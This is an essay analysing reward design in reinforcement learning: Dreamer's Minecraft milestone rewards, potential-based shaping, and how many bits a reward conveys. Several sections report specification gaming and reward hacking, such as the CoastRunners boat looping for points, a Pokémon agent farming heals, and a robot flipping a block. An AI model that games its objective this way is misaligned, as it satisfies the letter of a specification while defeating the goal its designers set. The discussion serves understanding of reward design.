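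Samuel's real concern was responsibility. In draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) still thought Wiener's fears largely unjustified, and complained of people "flaying the computer for man's failings". He agreed with Wiener's 1952 view that the danger of machines came from human stupidity and not from any purpose of their own. Wiener still partly held this view in 1960, when he warned people to check that "the purpose put into the machine" was the one they wanted. Both men assumed that the purpose comes from people. But Wiener denied that the strategy must come from them too, and Samuel doesn't really answer him on this point with his remarks about will and intention.

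The view that machines only do what people tell them is too broad as a claim about discovery. If a version of Dreamer were rewarded only for the diamond and still learned to make furnaces, this view would imply that its designers had told it to make one just as surely as they did with the milestones. The view therefore doesn't support 827a, who complained specifically that the designers had rewarded the intermediate steps. In Samuel's terms, making a furnace without the milestones would be a subsidiary intention that the program derived, whereas the milestones make it one that the programmer specified in advance.

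The view is also awkward to apply to people. Creative Computing's *Can Computers Think?* (1977) quotes a researcher who accepted that computers do only what their programs make them do, but added that this "supports none of the implications that are commonly drawn from it". The researcher argued that humans can also learn and create because of a program, which they inherit and which experience then modifies. If running on such a program means being told what to do, then people never work anything out for themselves either.

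Samuel's supporters can answer that a programmer has intentions, whereas evolution has none and so tells nobody anything. This is a reasonable argument about responsibility but a much weaker one about discovery. Whether a child worked out how to open a gate depends on what the child knew and tried, even if somebody had deliberately designed the child's brain. Likewise, whether a program discovered something depends on what its designers supplied and what it had to find by trying.

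### Instructions and descriptions

*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) models the difference between instructing and informing mathematically. In its model, a speaker knows which mushrooms are good, and a listener comes to a patch with three different kinds and picks one. There are nine kinds in all, each with a colour and a pattern. Green adds 2 to a mushroom's value and blue subtracts 2, while spots add 1 and stripes subtract 1. Being red or plain doesn't change the value.

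The speaker can send either an *instruction* or a *description*. An instruction names a kind of mushroom to pick. A listener who takes it literally picks that kind if the patch has it, and otherwise picks at random. Sumers and colleagues call this a partial policy because it specifies what to do in only some states. A description gives the value of one feature, such as "blue is worth −2". The listener can use it on any patch, though it doesn't name an action.

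Which message is better depends on the *horizon*, H, the number of patches the listener will visit with only this message to go on. A longer horizon means more autonomy. A helpful speaker tries to maximise

(1/H) × (reward on the present patch) + (1 − 1/H) × (average reward on later patches).

Suppose the best choice on a patch is a spotted red mushroom, worth 1. A listener told to pick it earns 1 there. But spotted red mushrooms grow on only a third of all patches, and the listener guesses on the others, so the instruction earns an average of 0.25 on later patches. The description "green is worth 2" doesn't help on a patch without green mushrooms, but it earns an average of about 1.3 on later patches, where the best possible average is 1.75. The speaker should give the instruction when H is 1, but the description becomes the better choice as H grows.

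Sumers and colleagues then tested whether people communicate like this. They recruited 119 participants and kept the 99 who passed their checks. Each advised 28 tourists, for a total of 2,772 messages. Participants could see the patch a tourist was about to visit and knew whether the tourist would then visit zero, one or three more patches, which they couldn't see. They chose an instruction or a description from a menu and never found out how the tourists did. Most gave instructions when the tourist had only one patch to visit and descriptions when there were more to come, and 96 of the 99 used both.

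Without a message, a learning program lost 12.14 points over 25 choices compared with always picking the best mushroom. The loss fell to 10.23 when the program took a participant's message literally, and to 9.42, the best result, when it knew the horizon and also reasoned about why the speaker had chosen that message. A single message therefore removed 16 to 22% of the loss, and the program had to learn the rest of what it needed by trying mushrooms.

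A milestone reward has the form of a description, because it attaches a value to a feature of the situation, such as having a furnace, without specifying an action. It also shares a description's main advantage of applying in new situations. Dreamer starts each episode in a new world, where having a furnace still earns a reward of 1 but an instruction like "turn left at the lake" would be useless.

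However, the furnace reward misstates what the designers wanted, since they had no use for a furnace except as a step towards a diamond. Sumers and colleagues noticed that a speaker who cares only about results would sometimes exaggerate, for example by claiming that spots are worth 2 when they are worth 1, because the listener would then choose better. Their participants regularly preferred the true message, even though it led to a lower reward for the listener. By contrast, designers who reward furnaces state a value for its effect on behaviour, so a milestone reward partly serves as an instruction.

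One could object that "make a furnace" is an instruction at a higher level than "press this button". We can't settle this with the mushroom model, because it covers only single choices, and Sumers and colleagues leave sequences of actions and "instructions at different levels of abstraction" to future work. But even if we treat whole stages as actions, Dreamer's list is less than a partial policy, because it doesn't specify which item to go for in which situation. Most of the order comes from the rules of Minecraft, which the agent has to discover.

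I would therefore class milestone rewards as descriptions, with an exception that matters for Dreamer. Eight of the twelve items can each be made by pressing a single button. Once the agent has the ingredients and is standing in the right place, the milestone is one press away, as it is in the corridor, and the reward for the item becomes a reward for the correct action. For those presses, the milestones are about as close to instructions as evaluative feedback can be. For the log, the cobblestone, the iron ore and the diamond, the milestones identify something worth having, but the agent has to find the long series of actions that gets it.

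## Rewards that change the goal and rewards that only speed up learning

Dreamer received a reward for a furnace, which its designers wanted only as a step towards a diamond. Designers often add smaller rewards along the way when an agent almost never earns the reward for the goal itself. This is called *reward shaping*. The agent then learns from R + F, where R is the original reward and F is the addition, and the designer hopes that a policy that does well on the sum will also do well on R.

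A reward added to speed up learning can also change the goal. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because each lap earned it rewards while it headed towards the goal and lost it nothing while it rode away.

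A simplified version in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows the remedy. The agent loses 1 point for every move and gets 100 for reaching the goal. The designer then adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. The agent now gains 2 points when it moves forward and loses 1 when it moves back, so by going back and forth it gains 1 point per round and can eventually collect more than the 100 points for reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for each move in the wrong direction, the agent loses 2 points per round, as it did before the designer added anything.

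### Payments that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, turned this remedy into a theorem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and may choose these numbers freely. The added reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount. The agent receives the potential of the state it enters, slightly discounted, and pays back the potential of the state it leaves. The theorem states that every policy that is best under R + F is also best under R, and the other way round.

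The proof for a single episode takes only a few lines. Let the agent pass through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to the final state s_T. The added rewards contribute this much to the return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes out of the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) from the third, and so on to the end. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. All that remains is

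γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent can't influence where it starts, so the addition changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't affect their ranking. The same argument works from any later state, so the gap between a good action and a bad one doesn't change either. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a project on training robots to handle objects, relies on the same cancellation.

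The requirement that the potential be zero at the end of an episode is easy to overlook. If it isn't zero, the agent keeps γ^T Φ(s_T) and may get more reward by finishing in a state with a high potential, whether or not that state is the goal. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that researchers commonly limit the length of training episodes, so an episode can stop almost anywhere. The usual correction is to set the potential to zero at the last step of each episode, whatever state the agent is in. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) credits this correction to a 2017 paper by Grześ. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that when a program learns the potential, the designer has to impose this condition, because learning doesn't guarantee it.

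In the corridor with three doors, let the potential be the number of open doors, with zero at the end of an episode. The discount is again 0.9, and the original reward is 1 for the third door. A perfect episode then looks like this:

| Event | Original reward | Added reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First door opens | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Second door opens | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 | 0.8 |
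| Third door opens, episode ends | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | −1 |

The return is 0.9 + 0.72 − 0.81 = 0.81, the same as with the terminal reward alone. An agent that opens two doors and then presses a wrong button gets 0.9 + 0.72 − 1.62 = 0, also the same as before.

An addition that always cancels can still help because the agent receives it before it cancels. As with plain milestone rewards, Q-learning can raise an estimate as soon as the first door opens. A learning method that compared only the totals of whole episodes would gain nothing. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* criticizes the cancellation because all episodes that miss the goal end with the same return, so the agent gets no lasting incentive to move towards the goal. The paper proposes leaving the final potentials in place, which gives up the guarantee in exchange for faster learning.

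Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that this form is necessary unless the designer knows more about the environment, because any other addition may make an inferior policy the best one. An addition without this form can still be harmless in a particular environment. In the corridor, for example, plain milestone rewards leave the best policy unchanged because the agent can't earn all of them without opening all the doors.

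### A reward that works like a better first guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011), a note first published in 2003, shows that such a reward helps an agent in the same way as adjusting its initial estimates. The note compares two Q-learning agents. One receives the added rewards. The other receives only the original reward, but its estimate for each action in state s starts higher by Φ(s). If both go through the same experiences, every update changes their estimates by the same amount.

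In the corridor, the second agent starts with estimates of 0 for all four buttons at the first door, 1 at the second and 2 at the third. When it first opens the first door, it receives no reward, but the estimates at the second door are already 1, so its estimate for the button it pressed moves towards 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The first agent's estimate also moves towards 0.9, because it received a reward of 0.9. From then on, the two agents' estimates at any door differ by the same amount for all four buttons. Most rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between the buttons' estimates, so under those rules the two agents choose each button with the same probability.

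*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this result unrealistically strict because the two agents must have identical experiences. The objection seems overstated for agents that keep a separate estimate for every state and action, because if both choose actions with the same probabilities, their experiences differ only by chance. The objection is stronger for a program like Dreamer, whose neural networks adjust their estimates for many situations at once. Wiewiora left such cases to future research.

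Sutton and Barto suggested putting advice about how to reach the goal into the agent's initial value estimates. Potential-based shaping gives the same kind of advice through added rewards, so a misleading potential slows learning but never changes the goal.

The hint can be very large, though. Suppose the designer already knows the best possible return from every state and uses it as the potential. In an environment without chance events, the best action in each state then brings a total of 0, and every worse action brings less than 0. This is practically the reward for matching an expert, but with a proof that the goal stays the same. Whether a reward changes the goal and how much it gives away are therefore separate matters. (Even a perfect potential doesn't help automatically. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the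 benefit depends on the agent's first estimates. If they all start at zero, an untried action looks as good as the best one, and the agent has to try it to find out otherwise.)

### The milestone count as a potential

This scheme can easily include rewards for milestones. Ng, Harada and Russell tested it on a grid where the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Their potential rose with each flag by a fifth of the estimated length of the journey. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, asked ten people to name useful subgoals in simple navigation tasks, then set the potential to a constant times the number of subgoals reached so far.

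The same can be done on paper for Minecraft. Let R be 1 for a diamond and 0 otherwise, let Φ be the number of milestones the agent has reached, and ignore discounting for now. Each new milestone raises the potential by one, so the agent receives +1. On most steps the potential doesn't change, and the agent receives 0. On the last step the potential falls to zero, and the agent loses everything it received for milestones. An agent that dies after nine milestones therefore loses nine points at once and ends with 0, while one that has found a diamond ends with 1.

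Dreamer received the payments and never had to return them. Apart from discounting, that is the whole difference between its milestone rewards and a proper hint. (With Dreamer's discount of 0.997 the proper form would also include a small running charge. An agent with nine milestones would pay 9 × 0.003 = 0.027 on every step that brought it nothing new.)

The missing repayment can change which policy is best. Imagine a careful policy that mines for iron near the surface, always makes its iron pickaxe and never has time left for a diamond. A bolder policy looks for iron deep underground, where the diamonds are but also the lava. Half the time it gets all twelve items, and half the time it dies with nine. Their average scores, without discounting, depend on the reward function:

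| Reward function | Careful policy | Bold policy |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer's, +1 for each of twelve items | 11 | ½ × 12 + ½ × 9 = 10.5 |
| 1 for the diamond only | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 for the diamond, plus milestones in the potential-based form | 0 | 0.5 |
| The MineRL competition's scale | 547 | ½ × 1,571 + ½ × 163 = 867 |

Under Dreamer's reward, a policy that never finds a diamond scores higher than one that finds a diamond in half of its episodes. The second policy would have to succeed in more than two-thirds of episodes to score higher. On the competition's steeper scale, 28% would be enough. By flattening that scale, Dreamer's designers made it less likely that the best policy under their reward is also the best at finding diamonds.

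This doesn't show that Dreamer learned to avoid diamonds. An agent keeps the reward for each milestone it reaches, so once it has made an iron pickaxe, it can earn more only by finding a diamond. The conflict arises earlier, in choices such as where to dig for iron. Dreamer's low success rate probably has more to do with the difficulty of the task. But there is no guarantee that milestone bonuses leave the goal unchanged. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that giving each bonus only once stops an agent from collecting it repeatedly, but can still change which course of events earns the most reward.

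Designers have other ways to make reaching the goal the agent's best option. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) used an optimisation program to choose the rewards along a chain of 60 states. The rewards generally rose towards the end but stayed below zero until the goal, so the agent could not do better by lingering before it. Sowerby and colleagues recommend giving each successive subgoal a larger reward, whereas Dreamer's rewards are equal.

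### Subgoals that displaced the goal

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not for getting further round it. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

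Researchers call this *specification gaming*. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They collected around 60 examples and name badly designed shaping as one of several causes. In another of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Potential-based shaping would not have helped, because it preserves whatever behaviour the original reward makes optimal, even if that behaviour is unintended.

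A more recent case comes from Pokémon Red, a role-playing game in which the player trains creatures to fight. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) gave their agent 2 points for each story event, such as winning an important battle, and smaller rewards for reaching new places and higher levels. They also rewarded healing, because a healthy team gets further. Restoring one creature from zero to full health earned 2.5 points, more than a story event.

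When the agent started with the creature Bulbasaur, it reached the cave at Mt. Moon in 94% of episodes and stayed there. It fought wild bats called Zubats, and because Bulbasaur and the Zubats drained health from each other, a fight could go on almost endlessly. The agent earned a reward each time its health went up. It healed about 399 times per episode, compared with 23 for skilled human players, and never reached Cerulean City, the next milestone. Without the healing reward, the same agent reached the city in 26% of episodes.

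The agent gained points when its health rose but lost none when its health fell, which is the same fault that sent the bicycle round in circles. Dreamer's small health reward avoids this because its losses and gains cancel. Dreamer's milestones also avoid the boat's kind of loop, because each item counts only once per episode. The only way a subgoal can still displace Dreamer's goal is through the trade-off between the careful and the bold policy, which is a much milder problem.

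### Too literal, or not understood at all

People draw opposite lessons from such cases about whether rewards tell an agent what to do. One is that the agent doesn't understand rewards as instructions. A sailing pupil told to "pass those buoys" will realise that they mark the course, and won't keep circling one of them. The other is that the agent follows its instructions too literally. Krakovna and colleagues write that algorithms find ways "to do exactly what we tell them to do". Five years later, Danijar Hafner, at the same company, said in similar words that nobody had to tell Dreamer what to do.

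The literal reading is right that a reward function specifies the goal, but wrong that it specifies how to reach it. OpenAI's reward ranked possible episodes by their score, and circling in the lagoon scored more than finishing the race, so the agent learned to circle. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, think that calling this "reward hacking" or "specification gaming" unfairly blames the agent for correctly optimising a flawed objective. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agent to go to the lagoon or to time its turns, and the researchers were surprised when it did. If "exactly what to do" means the actions, specification gaming is some of the clearest evidence that a reward function doesn't contain them.

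Agents also do not reliably do what the reward specifies. In three of the other Pokémon experiments, at least one run in five learned to fight near the starting town and go home to be healed by the player's mother, while other runs under the same reward did not. Five people following the same instruction exactly would differ less. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent that earned a reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Running to the right had earned the same reward during training, although the designers had neither intended it nor written it into the reward.

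A milestone reward can therefore mark a stage as worth reaching, but it doesn't include the reason. The agent has no way to learn that a target matters because of the race, or a furnace because of the diamond. This weakens the commenter 827a's comparison with teaching, since a teacher normally explains what a step is for. The comparison still partly holds, because a pupil can also follow a list of stages without knowing what they lead to.

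### What designers add by trial and error

Published reward functions rarely produce failures as spectacular as the boat's. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, and suspect that the designers had already removed them by watching the agent and changing the reward. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. They wrote a formula with several weighted parts, trained an agent, watched it drive, and adjusted the weights or the parts until they were satisfied.

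This removes the failures that a designer happens to see. At least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded hints about good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, and none of the eight that Knox and colleagues examined in detail separated the hints from the goal. They then compared a car that stays parked with a car that crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation gave the crash the higher return. Using the same reasoning as the two-in-three threshold for the diamond, they also worked out how often a car could crash before staying parked scored better than driving. Under all nine, driving still scored better at a crash rate above their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds, although one was written for a racing game.

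In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward for a small grid world. The agent's goal was to spend as much time as possible not hungry, but it could only eat when it wasn't thirsty, and food and water were in different corners. Drinking was a subgoal, like making a furnace. The participants had to choose just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

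Of the 30 participants, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was not the intended one in at least some grid layouts. One participant gave the agent 0.3 points for every step it was hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stay at the water and drink forever. Booth and colleagues trace such errors to a habit of judging each situation separately as good or bad, without adding up what the agent would earn by staying in it. They found this habit in 83% of participants. Almost all participants (97%) rewarded more than the goal, even though the available algorithms could learn from a reward for the goal alone.

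Many participants also fitted the reward to a particular learning program. Twenty-two had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts. Fifteen of them had earlier dropped a reward function that did much better than their submission with at least one standard algorithm. In a separate test of 5,196 reward functions, Booth and colleagues found almost no relation between how well each worked with a discount of 0.99 and how well it worked with 0.8. A tuned reward therefore contains information about the learner as well as the task.

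Very little of this is visible in the finished formula. The Pokémon agent's reward for higher levels shrinks once the team's levels add up to 22. Pleines and colleagues chose that number as a reasonable strength for fighting the second gym leader, which is advice a player might give a friend. The reward for visiting a new place is 0.005. When they removed it, the agent reached no milestones, and when they multiplied it by ten, the agent explored almost exclusively and hardly ever won its first big battle. A reader can't tell from the formula how much depends on that small number. In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) added a mechanism against repeated actions, because agents trained on the game with heavily shaped rewards still often got stuck in loops or kept opening menus.

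Language models now do much of this tuning. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which a model writes several reward functions, a computer trains an agent on each, and the model revises the most successful one. In one run on a button-pressing task, the best of the first eight reward functions led to 89% success and the worst to none. The knowledge added to the reward function this way comes partly from whoever wrote the test used to compare the candidates, and that test can also be faulty. Two researchers on the project looked at nine agents that had scored at least 75% on a benchmark's rewards for walking or crawling, and judged the movements of all nine unnatural. They also wrote simple programs by hand that scored about as well by hopping backwards or rocking in place.

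Dreamer's rewards probably involved little hidden tuning. The agent gets the same reward for each of twelve items, and the list of items came from a competition, so there were few numbers to adjust. The designers also changed how fast blocks break, which is closer to what Knox and Booth describe, but that changed the game and not the reward.

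## How much staged rewards save and how much they say

Even a list of untuned rewards can greatly reduce how much an agent has to search. Hafner's group never ran Dreamer without its milestone rewards, so their results don't show how large the reduction was, but we can easily calculate it for a longer version of the corridor.

A combination lock has twelve stages with ten buttons at each. One button completes the stage, and any other ends the attempt and resets the lock. An agent that presses at random has a 1 in 10¹² chance of completing all twelve stages in an attempt, so with a terminal reward it waits an average of a trillion attempts for its first reward, or about 32,000 years at one attempt per second. With milestone rewards, an agent that remembers which buttons have earned a reward needs an average of ten guesses at each stage, or 120 in all. A correct guess doesn't end the attempt,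 so the agent opens the lock in about 109 attempts, which take less than two minutes.

| Reward | What the agent does | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal | Presses at random | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| Terminal | Never repeats a failed combination | 500,000,000,000 |
| Milestone | Remembers which buttons worked | 109 |
| Milestone | Also remembers which buttons failed | 55 |
| Terminal | Can see the stage, and tries to get further than before | 109 |

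As with the doors in the corridor, the designer only has to recognise a completed stage, perhaps by a click from the lock. The same reward function would work for every lock of this model, whatever its combination, so anyone who read the code would learn nothing about which buttons to press.

The last row of the table shows that an agent does as well with the terminal reward as with milestones if it can see which stage it has reached and its algorithm treats reaching a new stage as worthwhile in itself. The algorithm that solved Deep Sea, where Dreamer scored zero, was built for this kind of exploration. So milestone rewards save nine billion of the nine billion and one attempts only if the agent would otherwise search blindly. The lock is also an extreme case because it has a single solution and every mistake is fatal. In Minecraft, many sequences of actions lead to a diamond, and a wrong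 turn usually only wastes time.

### Subgoals that the agent can reach only once

Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, worked out the saving for a broader class of tasks. They consider *one-way* subgoals, each of which the agent can reach at most once per episode, such as picking up a key it can't drop. In their *single-path* setting, every route to the goal passes through all the subgoals in the same order. In the *multi-path* setting, different routes pass through different subgoals, but every route includes at least a certain number of them.

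They measure the work in sweeps of *value iteration*. This is a calculation for a computer that already knows what every action does. It starts with an estimate of zero for every state, and in each sweep it updates all the states at once with the rule

V(s) ← max [r + γV(s′)],

where the maximum is over the available actions. With a terminal reward, the value of the goal spreads outwards by one step per sweep. The agent can follow the estimates to the goal once they have spread back to its starting point, so the number of sweeps equals the distance from start to goal. With equal rewards for the subgoals on a single path, every subgoal is a source of value, and the estimates only have to cover the longest gap:

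max {D(start, g₁), D(g₁, g₂), …, D(g_N, goal)},

where D is the number of steps between two points and g₁ to g_N are the subgoals. In one of their examples, a small grid with walls, this reduces eight sweeps to three. In both cases the agent ends up on the shortest route.

The same calculation for the lock gives twelve sweeps with the terminal reward and one with milestones. The paper's model has no fatal mistakes, but the arithmetic still applies. This twelvefold saving is small compared with nine billion because value iteration begins with full knowledge of the environment, so no agent has to find the reward by chance before learning can start. The bound covers only the time it takes for information about a reward to spread back to earlier states, whereas nearly all the work in the lock is finding the reward.

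Zhai and colleagues tested intermediate rewards on Q-learning agents exploring MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, and counted how many of 100 agents reached the goal. In a maze with a single path, all 100 reached it after 36 episodes when they also got a point at certain squares, compared with 10 when they were rewarded only at the goal. In a larger maze with three routes closed off by locked doors, 90 agents reached the goal after 40 episodes when they were also rewarded for keys and doors, compared with 3 when they were rewarded only at the goal. After 160 episodes, 74 of the agents rewarded only at the goal reached it. Three algorithms based on neural networks showed a similar pattern.

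Rewarding intermediate steps also sped up learning in a small version of Pac-Man. After 500 episodes, an agent rewarded only for winning and penalised for losing won 0.1% of its games, while an agent that also got a point for each food pellet won 33%. After 2,500 episodes the two were almost level, at 96% and 98.4%. The pellets are one-way because Pac-Man can eat each of them only once. But when the agent also got a point for every move it survived, a reward it could earn repeatedly, it concentrated on dodging the ghost and won only 12.9% of its games after 2,500 episodes.

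The guarantee is weaker when there are several paths to the goal. As long as the reward for the goal isn't too large compared with the others, the agent needs only enough sweeps to find the nearest subgoal, then the next, until it reaches the goal. But going to the nearest subgoal each time may not produce the shortest route. Zhai and colleagues tested this in a maze with four doors, where each key and each door earned 2 points. When the goal earned 10 points, the agents settled on a 24-step route that passed through more doors. When it earned 1,000, they approached the shortest route of 12 steps.

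The discount of 0.9 explains the difference. Arriving after 12 steps instead of 24 adds about 2 points to the return if the goal is worth 10, and about 225 if it is worth 1,000. The longer route offered about 7.5 extra points for keys and doors, before discounting. But agents took much longer to learn the short route. After 350 episodes, all 100 agents in both groups reached the goal, but those with the larger goal reward still took about 21 steps.

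Dreamer's milestones fit these assumptions fairly well. Each item counts once per episode, all twelve rewards are equal, and the rules of Minecraft impose most of the order. But the proofs also require the outcome of every action to be certain, and they leave out time limits and death. The careful policy scored higher than the bold one under Dreamer's rewards because of time limits and death, even though both faced the same list of items. Zhai and colleagues warn that their theorems may not apply directly to video games such as StarCraft II, partly because such games involve chance.

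### When subgoal rewards slow an agent down

In their chain of 60 states, Sowerby and colleagues found that some subgoal rewards slowed learning. The agent started at the left end and had to reach the right end. Without subgoals, it lost 1 point at every step and gained 1 at the goal. They then made every third state a subgoal with a reward of −0.7 instead of −1, and the agent learned more slowly than it had without subgoals. When the subgoal rewards rose towards the goal, it learned faster than in either other case.

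They explain this by how far ahead an agent has to look. For each reward function, they calculated the smallest discount factor that still makes walking right the best policy. For the rising rewards it is 0.82, which corresponds to looking about six steps ahead. Without subgoals it is 0.92, or 13 steps, and with equal subgoals it is 0.95, or 20 steps. The bonus probably had to be so small because an agent in this chain can walk back and visit a subgoal again, so a large bonus could make it worthwhile to stay there.

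Even without subgoals, though, the agent in this comparison got some help from a penalty for each step. Sowerby and colleagues cite a 1993 analysis by Koenig and Simmons of agents that start with all their estimates at zero. If such an agent gets a reward only at the goal, its search time can grow exponentially with the number of states. If it instead loses a point at every step, it needs at most a number of steps proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Each action it has tried looks slightly worse than those it hasn't, so it keeps trying new ones. The penalty can make the search much shorter even though it contains no information about where the goal is.

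This works when an episode ends only at the goal. In the lock task, where any mistake ends the attempt, the agent would lose fewer points by failing immediately than by pressing twelve correct buttons.

Sowerby and colleagues also generated about ten million random reward functions for a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava. About 5,000 of them made the intended policy the best one. Agents trained on these 5,000 learned at very different speeds, although they all specified the same behaviour. Learning speed is therefore a poor guide to how much a designer has specified.

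### Counting what the designer states

Information theory can measure that amount directly. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits, so the number of bits depends on which possibilities were open beforehand. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) notes that identifying a complex environment typically takes an enormous or even infinite number of bits. But if the designer knows that the agent will play one of K arcade games, log₂ K bits are enough to identify the game.

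Alan Turing (1950) argued that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the information that reaches the pupil "does not exceed the total number of rewards and punishments applied". He imagined a child who has to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing the text, with a blow for every wrong guess, and who would end up "very sore indeed". He concluded that a teacher also needs "unemotional" channels of communication. The teacher could use rewards to train a machine to obey orders in some symbolic language, then teach it mostly by giving orders.

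The lock is consistent with Turing's limit. It has 10¹² possible combinations, so finding the right one takes log₂ 10¹², or about 40 bits. An agent that remembers its failures makes 66 tries on average at stages it hasn't yet solved, and gets a yes or no answer from each. It needs more than 40 answers because most give less than one bit. The first press at a new stage has a one in ten chance of success, so the agent can already expect it to fail, and the answer gives only 0.47 bits on average.

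With the terminal reward, the agent can be almost certain that any given attempt will fail, so it learns only about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ bits from the result. Over a trillion attempts, this adds up to about 41 bits, close to the 40 bits in the combination. Both reward functions therefore lead the agent to the same information, but the terminal reward provides very little of it per attempt.

Turing's limit is approximate for rewards as rare as Dreamer's, because when a reward arrives also carries information. Twelve rewards can be distributed over the 36,000 steps of an episode in about 2¹⁵³ ways, so their timing could in principle convey about 150 bits. Turing also assumed that the pupil receives no other information, whereas Dreamer learned most of what it knew about its surroundings from images, which came from the game rather than a teacher.

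The designers' own contribution is easier to count. There are about 400 items in Minecraft, and the number of ways to choose twelve of them is

400! / (12! × 388!) ≈ 3 × 10²².

Naming one such set takes about 75 bits, or about 103 if the order also matters. Dreamer's reward function doesn't specify an order, so 75 is the better figure. Naming the diamond alone would take between 8 and 9 bits.

Seventy-five bits is nearly twice the information in the full solution to the lock, but very little compared with a full set of instructions for Minecraft. A recording of 24,000 choices among Dreamer's 25 actions, the length of a skilled player's trip to a diamond, could take up to 111,000 bits. This figure overstates what an agent needs to know, because a great many sequences would lead to a diamond, and none of them would work in a different world.

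The figure of 75 also depends on what the reader already knows. Eight of the twelve items are the ones Dreamer can make with its special buttons. A reader who had seen the controls and guessed that everything the buttons make earns a reward would need only about 30 bits to learn the other four items. For that reader, more than half of the information in the rewards repeats what the designers had put into the controls.

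### Why a few bits can save so much search

Suppose the designer of the lock keeps the terminal reward but reveals some of the combination. Each stage revealed provides 3.3 bits and makes the search ten times shorter. To reduce the search to about 100 attempts, the designer would have to reveal ten of the twelve stages, or 33 bits. The milestone rewards shorten the search nearly as much without revealing any of the combination.

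Staged rewards shorten the search by letting the agent check each stage separately. The agent then has 10 + 10 + … + 10 possibilities to test, instead of the 10 × 10 × … × 10 it would have if it could only test whole combinations. The designer supplies the test for each stage, and the agent finds the answers by pressing buttons on the lock.

Supplying a test can require a different kind of knowledge. Suppose the lock has 400 small lights, twelve of which come on when the agent completes a stage, while the rest flicker for irrelevant reasons. To reward the right twelve, a designer has to identify them, which takes 75 bits, as in Minecraft. Those bits describe what progress looks like, but the agent still has to find all 40 bits of the combination, which describe how to make progress.

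The amount of search the rewards save therefore doesn't show that the designers supplied the method. Dreamer's twelve rewards may have spared it a practically endless search without supplying the method.

### What an optimal agent must have learned

An agent that has found the best policy must have picked up some information about its environment, and Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much. They consider an environment with n states and m actions in each. Somebody who knows nothing about it treats every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely. That person then learns which policy is best under a given reward. The answer provides exactly

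n log₂ m

bits about the environment. With 100 states and four actions, this is 100 × 2 = 200 bits.

The proof uses a symmetry between policies. There are mⁿ policies that choose one of m actions in each of n states. If policy A is best in some environment, we can make another policy B best by swapping the effects of their chosen actions in every state where they differ. Each policy is therefore best in an equal share of all environments, and ties are too rare to affect the calculation. Learning which policy is best narrows the possible environments to 1/mⁿ of the total, which provides log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits of information. For the lock, which has twelve stages and ten buttons, this is about 40 bits, the information in its combination.

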